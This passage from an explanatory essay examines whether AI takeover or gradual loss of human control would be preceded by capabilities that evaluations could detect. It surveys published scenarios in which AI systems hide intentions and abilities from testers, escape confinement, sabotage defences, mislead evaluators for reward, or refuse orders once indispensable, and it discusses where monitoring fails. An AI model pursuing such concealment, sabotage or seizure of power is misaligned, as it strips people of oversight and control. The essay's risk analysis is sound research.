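These methods require deception, persuasion and hacking, all of which are on Shevlane and colleagues' list. The argument from numbers therefore still depends on dangerous capabilities, but it implies that they become dangerous at a lower level. Two of Karnofsky's own later tripwires concern whether a model could raise a state's weapons programme or cyber operations to the level of the world's best. A model could fall well short of that while a hundred million copies of it achieved something comparable, which a test of one copy would not detect.

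The natural reply is that so many AI copies would need a lot of hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of AI, explained in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that people can copy software for free but have to pay for every piece of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws about 700 watts. Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies on such chips would take 30 million of them and 21 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power, but nobody could hide an installation anywhere near that size, and people would have to make the chips and keep the power stations running.

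However, counting chips wouldn't show whether the AIs running on them would side with humans. Karnofsky expects people to create most of the AI population themselves, for profit, so the servers would be visible and doing paid work until the AIs had a good chance of winning. If people instead kept AI scarce, a single escaped system could start with a few rented servers, which might look like those of a trading firm. A monitor would need to know how much computing power AIs were using without effective human supervision, and that depends on how people use AI as well as on what any model can do.

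The copies would also have a lot in common. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading models, there would be "basically 10 minds" making most decisions. Shared values would help the copies cooperate against people, but would also let testers learn something about a million AIs by examining one.

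### A route that nobody can list

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) answers a reader's question, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, with a comparison to the chess program Stockfish. Predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat an ordinary player.

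It may seem odd to be sure of the result of a game while being unsure of every move that leads to it. The two fit together if we write the chance of a win as a sum over possible moves:

P(win) = P(m₁) × P(win | m₁) + P(m₂) × P(win | m₂) + …

An onlooker might give no move more than a 10% chance of being played next and still put Stockfish's chance of winning at 99%, because Stockfish will choose a move that leads to a win. If the move looks like a mistake, the onlooker should suspect that Stockfish's search has found something in the position that people have missed.

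Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter AI to achieve its goals by means that people can't foresee. Their book includes a story of one takeover, but a flaw in that story wouldn't refute their argument. Someone could think every published scenario is unlikely and still be confident that a sufficiently capable AI would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares think takeover requires a very general capability, skill at predicting and steering events, and they deny that anyone can name a narrower requirement. This capability is close to the "sufficient general ability" that every scenario requires, which gives a monitor nothing specific to test.

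One weakness of the chess comparison is that both players start with the same pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur's games against a strong program that started with fewer pieces. When the program started without its queen, he beat it by trading off pieces until his extra queen decided the game. When it started without two bishops, he won two games out of four. When it was missing only a rook, he lost about twenty in a row. Great skill can make up for a moderate disadvantage but not for an overwhelming one, and people start with nearly all the resources. But unlike a chess program, an AI could postpone the contest, behaving well for years while people gave it more resources.

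### Is there a sharp before and after?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* to a different part of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods. In a passage a reader quotes under Barak's post, they say that people must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards, in conditions nobody has been able to test.

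Barak thinks this division is far too sharp, because capabilities have grown quickly but continuously and AI systems will pass human level in different skills at different times. He complains that treating takeover as a single event hides the separate abilities it would involve, such as hacking and making biological weapons, which models will probably acquire at different stages. He also expects people to use the same improving AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it.

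He also argues that takeover requires certain inclinations in an AI. It would have to resist attempts to change its goals and covertly pursue goals nobody gave it. Barak expects that if alignment work fails, these tendencies will grow with each generation of models, so people will see them cause real-world damage long before anything on the scale of extinction. He illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Bob, who starts as an intern and is promoted to manager, mayor and eventually ruler of a country. Bob's takeover would come as a surprise only if every version of him hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

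Yudkowsky replied in the comments that continuous growth doesn't remove the gap he is worried about, between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the people who would have learned. Another commenter described the problem using two levels of capability. If AIs above level X can reliably hide their intentions, and takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, Y, then researchers can study only the schemers below X and must hope that their methods still work all the way up to Y.

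This exchange is mostly about alignment, but Barak's objection is more useful for capability testing. If hacking ability rises gradually, testers can measure it at many points, even when they can't determine the model's goals. They can't rely on those measurements if models hide their abilities as well as their intentions. Barak grants that if AI models across the economy suddenly and simultaneously acted with malice, they could do damage up to human extinction. He doubts this could happen without a series of smaller failures first, although he allows that people might explain those away.

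### Would better defences close the routes?

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, criticizes Kokotajlo's forecast that the world will reach either utopia or human extinction by 2030. For the sake of argument, Buterin accepts the forecast's schedule for superhuman AI, but he asks why only the attackers benefit from it. He argues that if the most powerful AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second most powerful should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. People might also wear devices that produce medicines inside their bodies as an infection begins. Buterin thinks a war with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous, but unlikely to wipe out humanity.

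His argument matters for monitoring because it implies that the level at which a capability becomes dangerous depends on the defences it meets. A pathogen that would be catastrophic in a city whose buildings lack air filters might be containable if they had them. Better defences would raise the dangerous level and give testers more time.

Buterin had found biological weapons, hacking and persuasion each far from certain to work. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the discussion that Kokotajlo started, replied, in a version of the chess argument, that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any on his list. The commenter added that AIs would also be designing the defences, and that if the best AIs were all on the same side, they could fail to build whichever defence would have stopped them, or build it badly.

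Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability could defeat any *particular* strategy, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. In his forecast the leading companies have merged or fallen too far behind, and he feared that even a six-month lead would be decisive. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought six months mattered less, since an AI would need years to build the physical means for a takeover. He also proposed that a company check for sabotage by asking both its AI and a group of human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what an omission meant, so the AI could neglect the crucial projects and no one could prove bad faith.

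Buterin's reply requires at least one strong AI that isn't part of the attack and that people can trust to build defences. Whether there is one depends on how many companies are near the frontier and how well they have aligned their models, which a capability test of the leading model can't measure.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and reject the idea that a smarter system is automatically more powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions. They attribute human power to the use of tools rather than raw intelligence, and they consider "superintelligence" incoherent because it conflates a system's capabilities with the effects it can have on the world.

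*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a Substack essay, explains the disagreement using a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's work. People who worry about superintelligence think higher capability leads almost directly to greater power, and they look for ways to control a powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, while people are still deciding how much power a capable system will have. Their many proposed methods include audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

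If they are right, the chess comparison leaves out the decisive step. The rules let Stockfish move every piece on its side of the board, but whether an AI controls a bank or a power station depends on people's decisions, which other people can inspect. A monitor could then watch for an AI accumulating power without knowing what the AI would do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is a good answer to the claim that AI takeover is unstoppable, but it doesn't support the claim that capability tests will give warning. It shifts monitoring from a system's capability to its access. It also assumes that people will withhold power from a system that is capable enough to use it well. The same Substack essay points out that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China could speed up adoption, and a company that kept its AI on minimal permissions might lose business to one that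 didn't.

### Many routes, and only one has to be open

Sotala makes his argument in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a summary of a longer chapter. He noticed that most discussions followed a single plot in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics rightly objected that such a detailed story was unlikely. Sotala answers that any of several scenarios could lead to catastrophe, so the overall risk can be considerable even if each scenario is improbable.

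He divided the scenarios into parts. An AI might gain its advantage by improving itself, by gradually taking over functions from people, or through what he calls "crucial capabilities", which might be enough without superintelligence. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, for ideological reasons or out of misplaced confidence. It might also stay officially confined while everyone followed its advice.

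Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) gives nine sources of capability and nine ways to gain autonomy, counting each alternative separately. The AI may work alone or with others, and it may gain either a decisive advantage or a "major" one, which means enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. That makes 9 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 324 combinations. Many overlap or make little sense, and nobody would need 324 separate tests, because monitors for all nine sources of capability would cover every combination. But Sotala's list of crucial capabilities includes "something else" after biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and no one can build a test for an unspecified capability.

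Sotala also expects the dangerous level of capability to vary. An AI with a slim chance of success might act anyway if it thought a rival AI would otherwise succeed first. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that an AI able to do science and engineering might outperform people through speed, mathematical ability or one of several other advantages, any of which could be enough alone.

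The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are five routes to takeover, each with a 90% chance of being closed, and suppose that whether one is closed has no bearing on the others. Then

P(all five closed) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one is open. To bring that down to 10%, defenders would have to make each route about 98% likely to be closed. With twenty routes at 90% each, the chance that at least one is open rises to 88%.

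These are illustrative numbers, and the assumption of independence does much of the work. Suppose instead that every route needs the same first step, such as operating for months without detection, and that an AI has a 20% chance of being able to do it. Each route also needs a step of its own, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Any single route is still open with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, as before. But the chance that at least one of the five is open is now

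0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19.

| Number of routes | At least one open, if independent | At least one open, with a shared first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

If all the routes share a step, the total can never exceed 20%, however many routes there are. That step is a chokepoint well worth monitoring. If testers found that an AI could do it, the chance that at least one of the five routes was open would rise from 19% to 97%. Barak claims that takeover requires covert action, which in effect means that such a step exists. He describes covert action as an inclination, though, so a tester would have to look for the matching ability.

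The 41% is the chance that at least one of the five routes is open, but an AI would also have to find an open one. If it couldn't tell which routes were open, and had only one attempt before people shut it down, it would succeed 10% of the time. To do better, it would have to scout the defences without attracting attention, which again takes stealth.

Soares calls his own view disjunctive in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), but he is counting the ways humanity could fail. He lists things that have to go right for people to survive, such as researchers noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it, the first company to build a highly capable AI caring about alignment in the right way, and nobody leaking the technology. Because so much has to go right, he puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people alive in 2022 above 90%. He admits that a civilisation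 competent enough to manage one of these things would be more likely to manage the others, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of the separate chances, but he doesn't think civilisation is that competent.

A reader of Soares's post objected that it left out the premise that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. The objection is fair about takeover routes, because Soares's list shows how people might end up facing a hostile AI, but not that the AI would have many ways to win.

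### Tests cannot show that the list is complete

All of these arguments make it hard to decide what to test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why better testing wouldn't remove this difficulty. Both worked at MIRI, but their argument doesn't depend on MIRI's forecasts.

A test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do, because the model may fail when testers haven't found the best way to use it, as with GPT-3. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. When researchers on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

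When the concern is misuse by people, testers can in principle find the dangerous abilities, because they only have to be better than the attackers at drawing them out of a model. An AI acting on its own is harder to test for, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. Further training can sometimes force a model to show an ability it has been hiding, but testers need examples of the skill to train it on, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered.

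Barnett and Thiergart also argue more broadly that evaluations can miss threats nobody thought to test for. Evaluators have to know which capabilities to look for, and AI systems learn from very different material than people do. A language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no biologist had considered. Evaluators can choose tests that cover every scenario on their list. But if there is another scenario that involves none of the steps they test, a model can fail every test and still be able to carry it out, and the scores can't show whether such a scenario exists.

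Evaluators can partly cover scenarios they haven't listed by monitoring steps that those scenarios would probably share. An unfamiliar plan would still use energy, materials and machines, so someone tracking the flow of power and chips might notice it without understanding it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the physics of energy is so well understood that even a superintelligence would probably build something people had at least considered.

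Evaluators could also test for stealth. But to rely on either test, they need a reason, independent of the test results, to think that *every* route to takeover includes the step being tested.

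## The case that control can be lost without a takeover attempt

The scenarios so far have involved AI systems that try to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever sought power, because people would keep replacing one another with machines that do ordinary jobs better or more cheaply. This wouldn't be a takeover in the strict sense, since nobody seizes anything. It still matters here because the claim that a dangerous capability must come first also covers catastrophes as bad as a takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues think this one could end in human extinction.

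### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. A factory stops if its workers leave, and a government that loses the loyalty of its soldiers and taxpayers may not last long. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

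Culture has also depended on people. A custom that left its followers unable to feed themselves would die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, praises in particular the point that cultures have so far evolved within limits that keep people alive and productive, and that those limits would disappear if AI did the work.

AI that can do ordinary work gradually removes the need for people. It could also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. For instance, if a company already profits from products that harm its customers, an AI that is better at raising profits may do more harm. Neither process requires a jump in ability or coordination among AI systems.

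### From wages to the state's need for its citizens

AI could weaken people's political power by first lowering their wages. When AI can do a job for less than a person can, wages for that job fall towards the cost of the AI, or the job disappears. A firm that can buy a month of bookkeeping from an AI for $200, for example, has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more. The income goes instead to the owners of the AI, the chips and the land. Households then have less to spend, and spending is one of the main ways ordinary people influence what companies make. Companies turn to customers who still have money, such as governments, wealthy owners and other companies.

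The government's income then shifts. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and the state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Its revenue is

0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 + 8 = 26.

Now suppose automation triples output to 300 but halves total wages to 30. At the same tax rates, revenue becomes

0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 270 = 9 + 54 = 63.

The state collects more than twice as much as before, but the share that comes from wages has fallen from 69% to 14%. The numbers are invented to illustrate that people can be disempowered without being poor. This government could easily support everyone who had lost a job, but it would no longer need them to earn anything.

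Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with a rentier state, which lives off oil or another natural resource. Rulers with oil to sell have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and so less reason to educate their citizens or give them a say. Norway is the obvious counterexample, having remained a democracy since it found oil in the 1960s, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

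Governments need people for more than money. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and civil servants can strike. If AI ran the police, the army and the ministries, citizens would also lose the ability to restrain the government by refusing to cooperate. Elections might continue, but citizens would depend on the state far more than it depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect damage to one institution to spread to others, so people may not be able to use one to repair another, for example by passing laws to protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer still. A state that uses AI to influence culture can make it harder for citizens to organise. All this could happen while every AI pursues the goal its owner gave it, so Kulveit and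 colleagues conclude that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

### Why people might not notice, or might notice and be unable to stop

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how people could lose control without agreeing that anything was wrong. He starts from the claim that trial and error works only for goals that someone can measure fairly quickly. For example, a campaign can find out by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants.

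Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects organisations' ability to reach measurable targets to improve much faster than their ability to achieve what the targets stand for. A police force that aims for fewer complaints could prevent crime, or it could suppress complaints and hide its failures. Investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world.

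For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better targets. As the systems became more complex, that job would also become too hard for human reasoning, and people would hand it to machines with measurable targets of their own. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a time, so well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well, and there might never be a time when everyone recognised the problem.

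A critic in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* doubts that measurable targets influence politics so strongly, since politicians ignore most of economists' advice on raising GDP. The reply is that human reasoning is currently almost the only thing steering the future, and that it will lose relative influence once other kinds of reasoning can do the same, even if people benefit from the change.

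Christiano's scenario does involve dangerous capabilities. Manipulation and deception improve continuously by trial and error until they overwhelm human reasoning, and persuasion is on Shevlane and colleagues' list, Karnofsky's list and the 2026 loss-of-control list. But the manipulation comes from whole organisations pursuing their targets, so a tester who examined one of the models involved might find only a good adviser or copywriter.

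*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes people who eventually agree that something is wrong but can't stop it. In this scenario, technology companies sell software to help managers, who discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, begin trading mainly with one another because human partners are slow. They become a "production web" that can run without outside input. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and the firms' goods are very cheap.

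The low prices help protect the companies, because courts that judge monopolies by consumer welfare can find no harm. Regulators also can't follow the companies' transactions. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to close. The machines eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

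Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competition keeps automation going, because a company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does. Correcting or closing a single company therefore changes little. Because management is automated before engineering in one version and after it in another, the order in which AI acquires skills is also a poor guide for a monitor.

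### Small harms and steep slopes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, which are abrupt, with "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived brings it down. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises her main scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, attackers use AI against computers and biological defences, surveillance grows, trust declines, economies become unstable and people lose rights. These harms slowly converge and set off an irreversible collapse.

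Suppose a society can survive any shock up to size 10, and a shock of size 6 occurs every few decades. If each of five harms lowers the limit by 1, any one of them leaves it at 9, but all five together lower it to 5, and the next shock of size 6 is a catastrophe. Someone who assessed the harms separately would call each one tolerable. Several of the abilities involved, such as hacking and manipulation, are on the lists of dangerous capabilities, but they matter here at levels well below those needed for a single catastrophic attack.

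Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offer a more general way to think about these scenarios. Analysts at the time usually divided AI risks into misuse, where a person means harm, and accidents, where a system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, where a technology changes the incentives around it so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They cite a well-known but disputed theory that railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Because European railway timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war.

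AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve AI at all.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a technical failure. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

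Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would remain about the same if one person or system behaved differently. If it would, asking what made the situation dangerous is more useful than asking what triggered the harm. Testing a model examines one possible trigger, which is why Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan for testing models.

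### What the accounts require

The accounts require different AI capabilities, but in all five, people and companies respond to AI in ways that make sense for each of them at the time.

| Account | What AI has to be able to do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Most ordinary work, better or more cheaply than people | Replace workers, officials and artists |
| Measurable targets | Reach such targets far better than people can | Hand over decisions, then the job of correcting them |
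| Production web | Management, engineering and manufacturing | Automate to keep up with rivals |
| Accumulative risk | Several narrower tasks, such as surveillance and manipulation | Put up with each harm separately |
| Structural risk | Varies; tracking submarines is one example | React to what rivals have or might have |

The first three scenarios require AI that is broadly competent at ordinary work, mass adoption, and enough competition to put anyone who refuses to adopt it at a serious disadvantage. Only competence is a capability, so whether these scenarios contradict the claim depends on whether competence counts as the kind of warning sign the claim describes.

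The same capability appears in all three and seems to be necessary. An AI that could only keep books would put bookkeepers out of work, but they could find other jobs, as people have after earlier inventions. Workers lose their bargaining power for good only when machines can do most of those other jobs too. Accumulative and structural risks fit this pattern less clearly, because a few narrow systems might be enough to cause them.

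A tester could also easily name the capability in advance, as the share of paid work that AI can do for less than a person costs, but would find it much harder to say what share is dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes the competence behind gradual loss of control as variable, so a tester has no fixed level to look for. Progress comes one job at a time, and its effects depend on prices, laws and customs. The same model might replace half the clerks in one country and hardly any in another.

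The weak reading of the claim, that every scenario includes some capability that testers could identify, holds if ordinary competence counts as one. But an alarm triggered by ordinary competence would be as useless as one triggered by general ability, because harmless systems would set it off too. The danger depends on how much people come to rely on AI and whether they could manage without it. *Dimensional Characterization* therefore predicts that much of the work of managing this risk will happen downstream of the models, by guiding how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

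### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He points out that all the feedback loops in both accounts make matters worse, and neither includes loops in which harm provokes resistance that reduces the harm. He calls this technological determinism, because people appear as onlookers while the technology develops by its own logic.

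Jedlička has many historical examples of resistance to draw on. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, in open conflict with movements of people it has displaced. He also expects adoption to move at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

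His title refers to an upheaval that could come before the technology people fear. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which anticipation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. People who expect to lose control might act on that expectation and so prevent the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. A fuller reply is that the examples of resistance come from societies that still needed workers. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If AI can do the work, strikers lose the leverage that made earlier movements effective, though they can still vote or sabotage machines. Even the Luddites, whose employers needed labour, did not stop the power loom. Christiano also expects popular demands for reform but thinks they will be poorly directed. In one of Critch's stories,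 the countries with the loosest rules boom while stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance, so differences between countries may not last.

Resistance is therefore most likely to work while AI still can't do most jobs, but that is also when the harm is smallest and the case for drastic action is weakest. Jedlička allows that governments might suppress resistance and so entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest erupted. Still, his critique makes a smooth decline less plausible. It also suggests that the decline would be easier to see, since people would be very likely to notice a government using AI to put down a mass movement.

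### Could owners and voters change their minds?

Another objection is that people could reverse course as long as AI systems obeyed them. Owners could order their companies to hire people again, and voters could elect a government that taxed AI heavily and shared out the money. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz still treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power. A commenter on the essay disputed the idea that technical work couldn't solve the problem, and thought corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, was directly relevant.

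One objection to the production web is that an automated chief executive loyal to its board would presumably tell the directors where the company was heading and ask what they wanted. When readers raised this, Critch answered that the board itself might end such conversations. Regular meetings slow a company down, so the directors would tell the system to make more decisions without them, even after it had warned them that the results would suit them less well. Each board would wish that all the others would slow down too, but would fall behind if it did so alone.

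How convincing this is depends on what it costs to keep serving people. Suppose companies that reinvest all their profits grow at 30% a year, and another company pays out a fraction d of its profits to support people. After t years its size relative to the others is about

e^(−0.3dt).

A company that pays out 5% of its profits to support people is still 86% as large as its rivals after ten years, while one that pays out half is only 22% as large. Competition alone would therefore not force very productive companies to abandon people whose support cost a few per cent of profits. Critch's case is stronger if the main disadvantage of keeping humans involved is delay, because a company that has to wait a day for human approval may lose every deal to rivals that decide in seconds.

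It also matters whom an obedient AI obeys. If it obeys shareholders, they can reverse course, but a bookkeeper who owns no shares cannot. The result might be permanent rule by a small group of people, which would be a disaster for everyone else, but some humans would still control the AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, humanity loses control to AI only if the owners lose control too, either because competition keeps dictating their decisions or because they no longer understand what they own.

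Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. He pointed to European aristocrats, who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off. Barnett thinks people could live as retirees do today, on property and investments rather than wages. He argues that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, and that most live safely because the law protects them.

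That law needs someone to enforce it. People have upheld one another's property rights in societies where they also needed one another's work and consent, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Another reply to Barnett was that AI systems that owned capital and managed it better than people would end up with nearly all of it. Both replies suggest that property would be a weaker guarantee than it is for a retiree today, though neither shows that people would lose their property.

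### Does a permanent loss need a seizure?

A defender of capability testing can go further and argue that if AI systems still obey, people can take back what they gave up, even if doing so is expensive. If the systems refuse and people can't override them, the systems are seizing power, which takes abilities such as deception, hacking or the use of force that testers can look for. On this view, a state between the two would not last, because people would either use reasonably obedient AI to repair the damage or, without it, soon lose whatever control they had left.

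Christiano's essay partly supports this. Its second half describes systems that seek influence for its own sake and gain it at first by being useful and looking harmless. They stop cooperating once humanity could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders run into the same problem when they try to respond. This ending has no battle, but the forces do disobey, so the defender can still count it as a seizure.

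Dependence on the machines could make the loss of control permanent even if they never disobey. In one version of Critch's production web scenario, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments would have to fight a civil war against both the companies and the people who rely on them to survive. The machines would not need to resist a shutdown if enough people resisted it for them. Human extinction would also make the loss permanent, and it could happen without a takeover attempt if the machines used up the farmland and oxygen in the course of their ordinary work.

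People could also lose the ability to govern. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that spend their money and staff on whatever crisis is most visible. Analysts who could have foreseen slower problems leave or move to emergency work. Officials rely more on AI, get less practice at making judgments, and eventually lack the expertise to challenge its recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These timescales depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is easier to believe than the timescales, since organisations do lose skills their staff stop using.

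The loss of control becomes irreversible when running essential services without AI would cost more than people are still willing and able to bear. No model need change on that day, and a test comparing that week's AI systems with the previous week's might find no difference. Lead time should be measured back from that date, because people would have had to act by then. An AI might seize control years later, but even a test that gave perfect warning of the seizure would come too late.

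The seizure might also take very little skill. An AI that already runs a country's army only has to stop carrying out the generals' orders, which depends on its propensities rather than its capabilities. It doesn't have to break into the army's computers or persuade the generals. If it had planned this in advance, it would have needed to hide the plan, and a test for stealth might have caught it. But Christiano's systems need not have been pretending or have had a plan to hide. They may behave well while cooperation is the best way to keep their influence and change course when it no longer is.

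## What the published scenarios depend on

An AI that commands an army because the generals gave it the job needs few of the skills on any list of dangerous capabilities. Detailed takeover scenarios can help show whether that case is unusual, because a detailed story has to specify, event by event, what the AI can do, what people have allowed it to do and what they notice. Seven well-known accounts, published between 2014 and 2025, are detailed enough to compare. The important question about each is which events its plot requires.

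### AIs that start with almost nothing

In the oldest account, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI starts in the worst position. Researchers build a system that eventually becomes better at improving AI than they are. It improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then secretly gathers money and computers while appearing cooperative. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it either talks someone into connecting it or hacks its way out. When it no longer needs secrecy, it may attack with weapons it has designed, or cover the planet with its own factories, so that people die as a side effect.

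In one illustration Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone to get the vials mixed. The mixture forms primitive molecular machines, which build better ones.

Most of the details can be changed. The AI can use persuasion instead of hacking, and it can do without weapons if its factories make the planet uninhabitable. But the scenario requires the AI to improve itself, hide its plans and become able to build and run machines without people. Bostrom thought the self-improvement might take only hours or days, in which case people would have to act before it started.

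In a more recent version, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons partly in a form that Galvanic's staff can't read. It escapes, raises money, gets people to work for it and causes an epidemic that gives people cancer. People then give Sable's copies computing power to look for treatments, and robots replace workers who are ill or dead. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only late in the story, because until then it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. Monitoring designed to detect an AI redesigning itself would therefore raise an alarm only after the escape and the epidemic. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration.

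### AIs that start inside the company

In most later scenarios, an AI company willingly supplies what Bostrom's system has to get by stealth. In Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), a company called Magma trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of the results. Alex learns to make creative plans and to understand its own training, including the psychology of its evaluators. Because these evaluators make mistakes, Alex can sometimes earn a higher score by misleading them.

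Magma then has many copies of Alex do research in fields such as chip design, biotechnology and AI itself. They produce decades' worth of innovation in months, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards, or whatever else it has come to pursue.

Cotra considers this exact story very unlikely. She uses it to work out what follows from three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this way of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only the obvious precautions against takeover. She doesn't think a more realistic plot would change her main conclusions unless it changed one of the assumptions.

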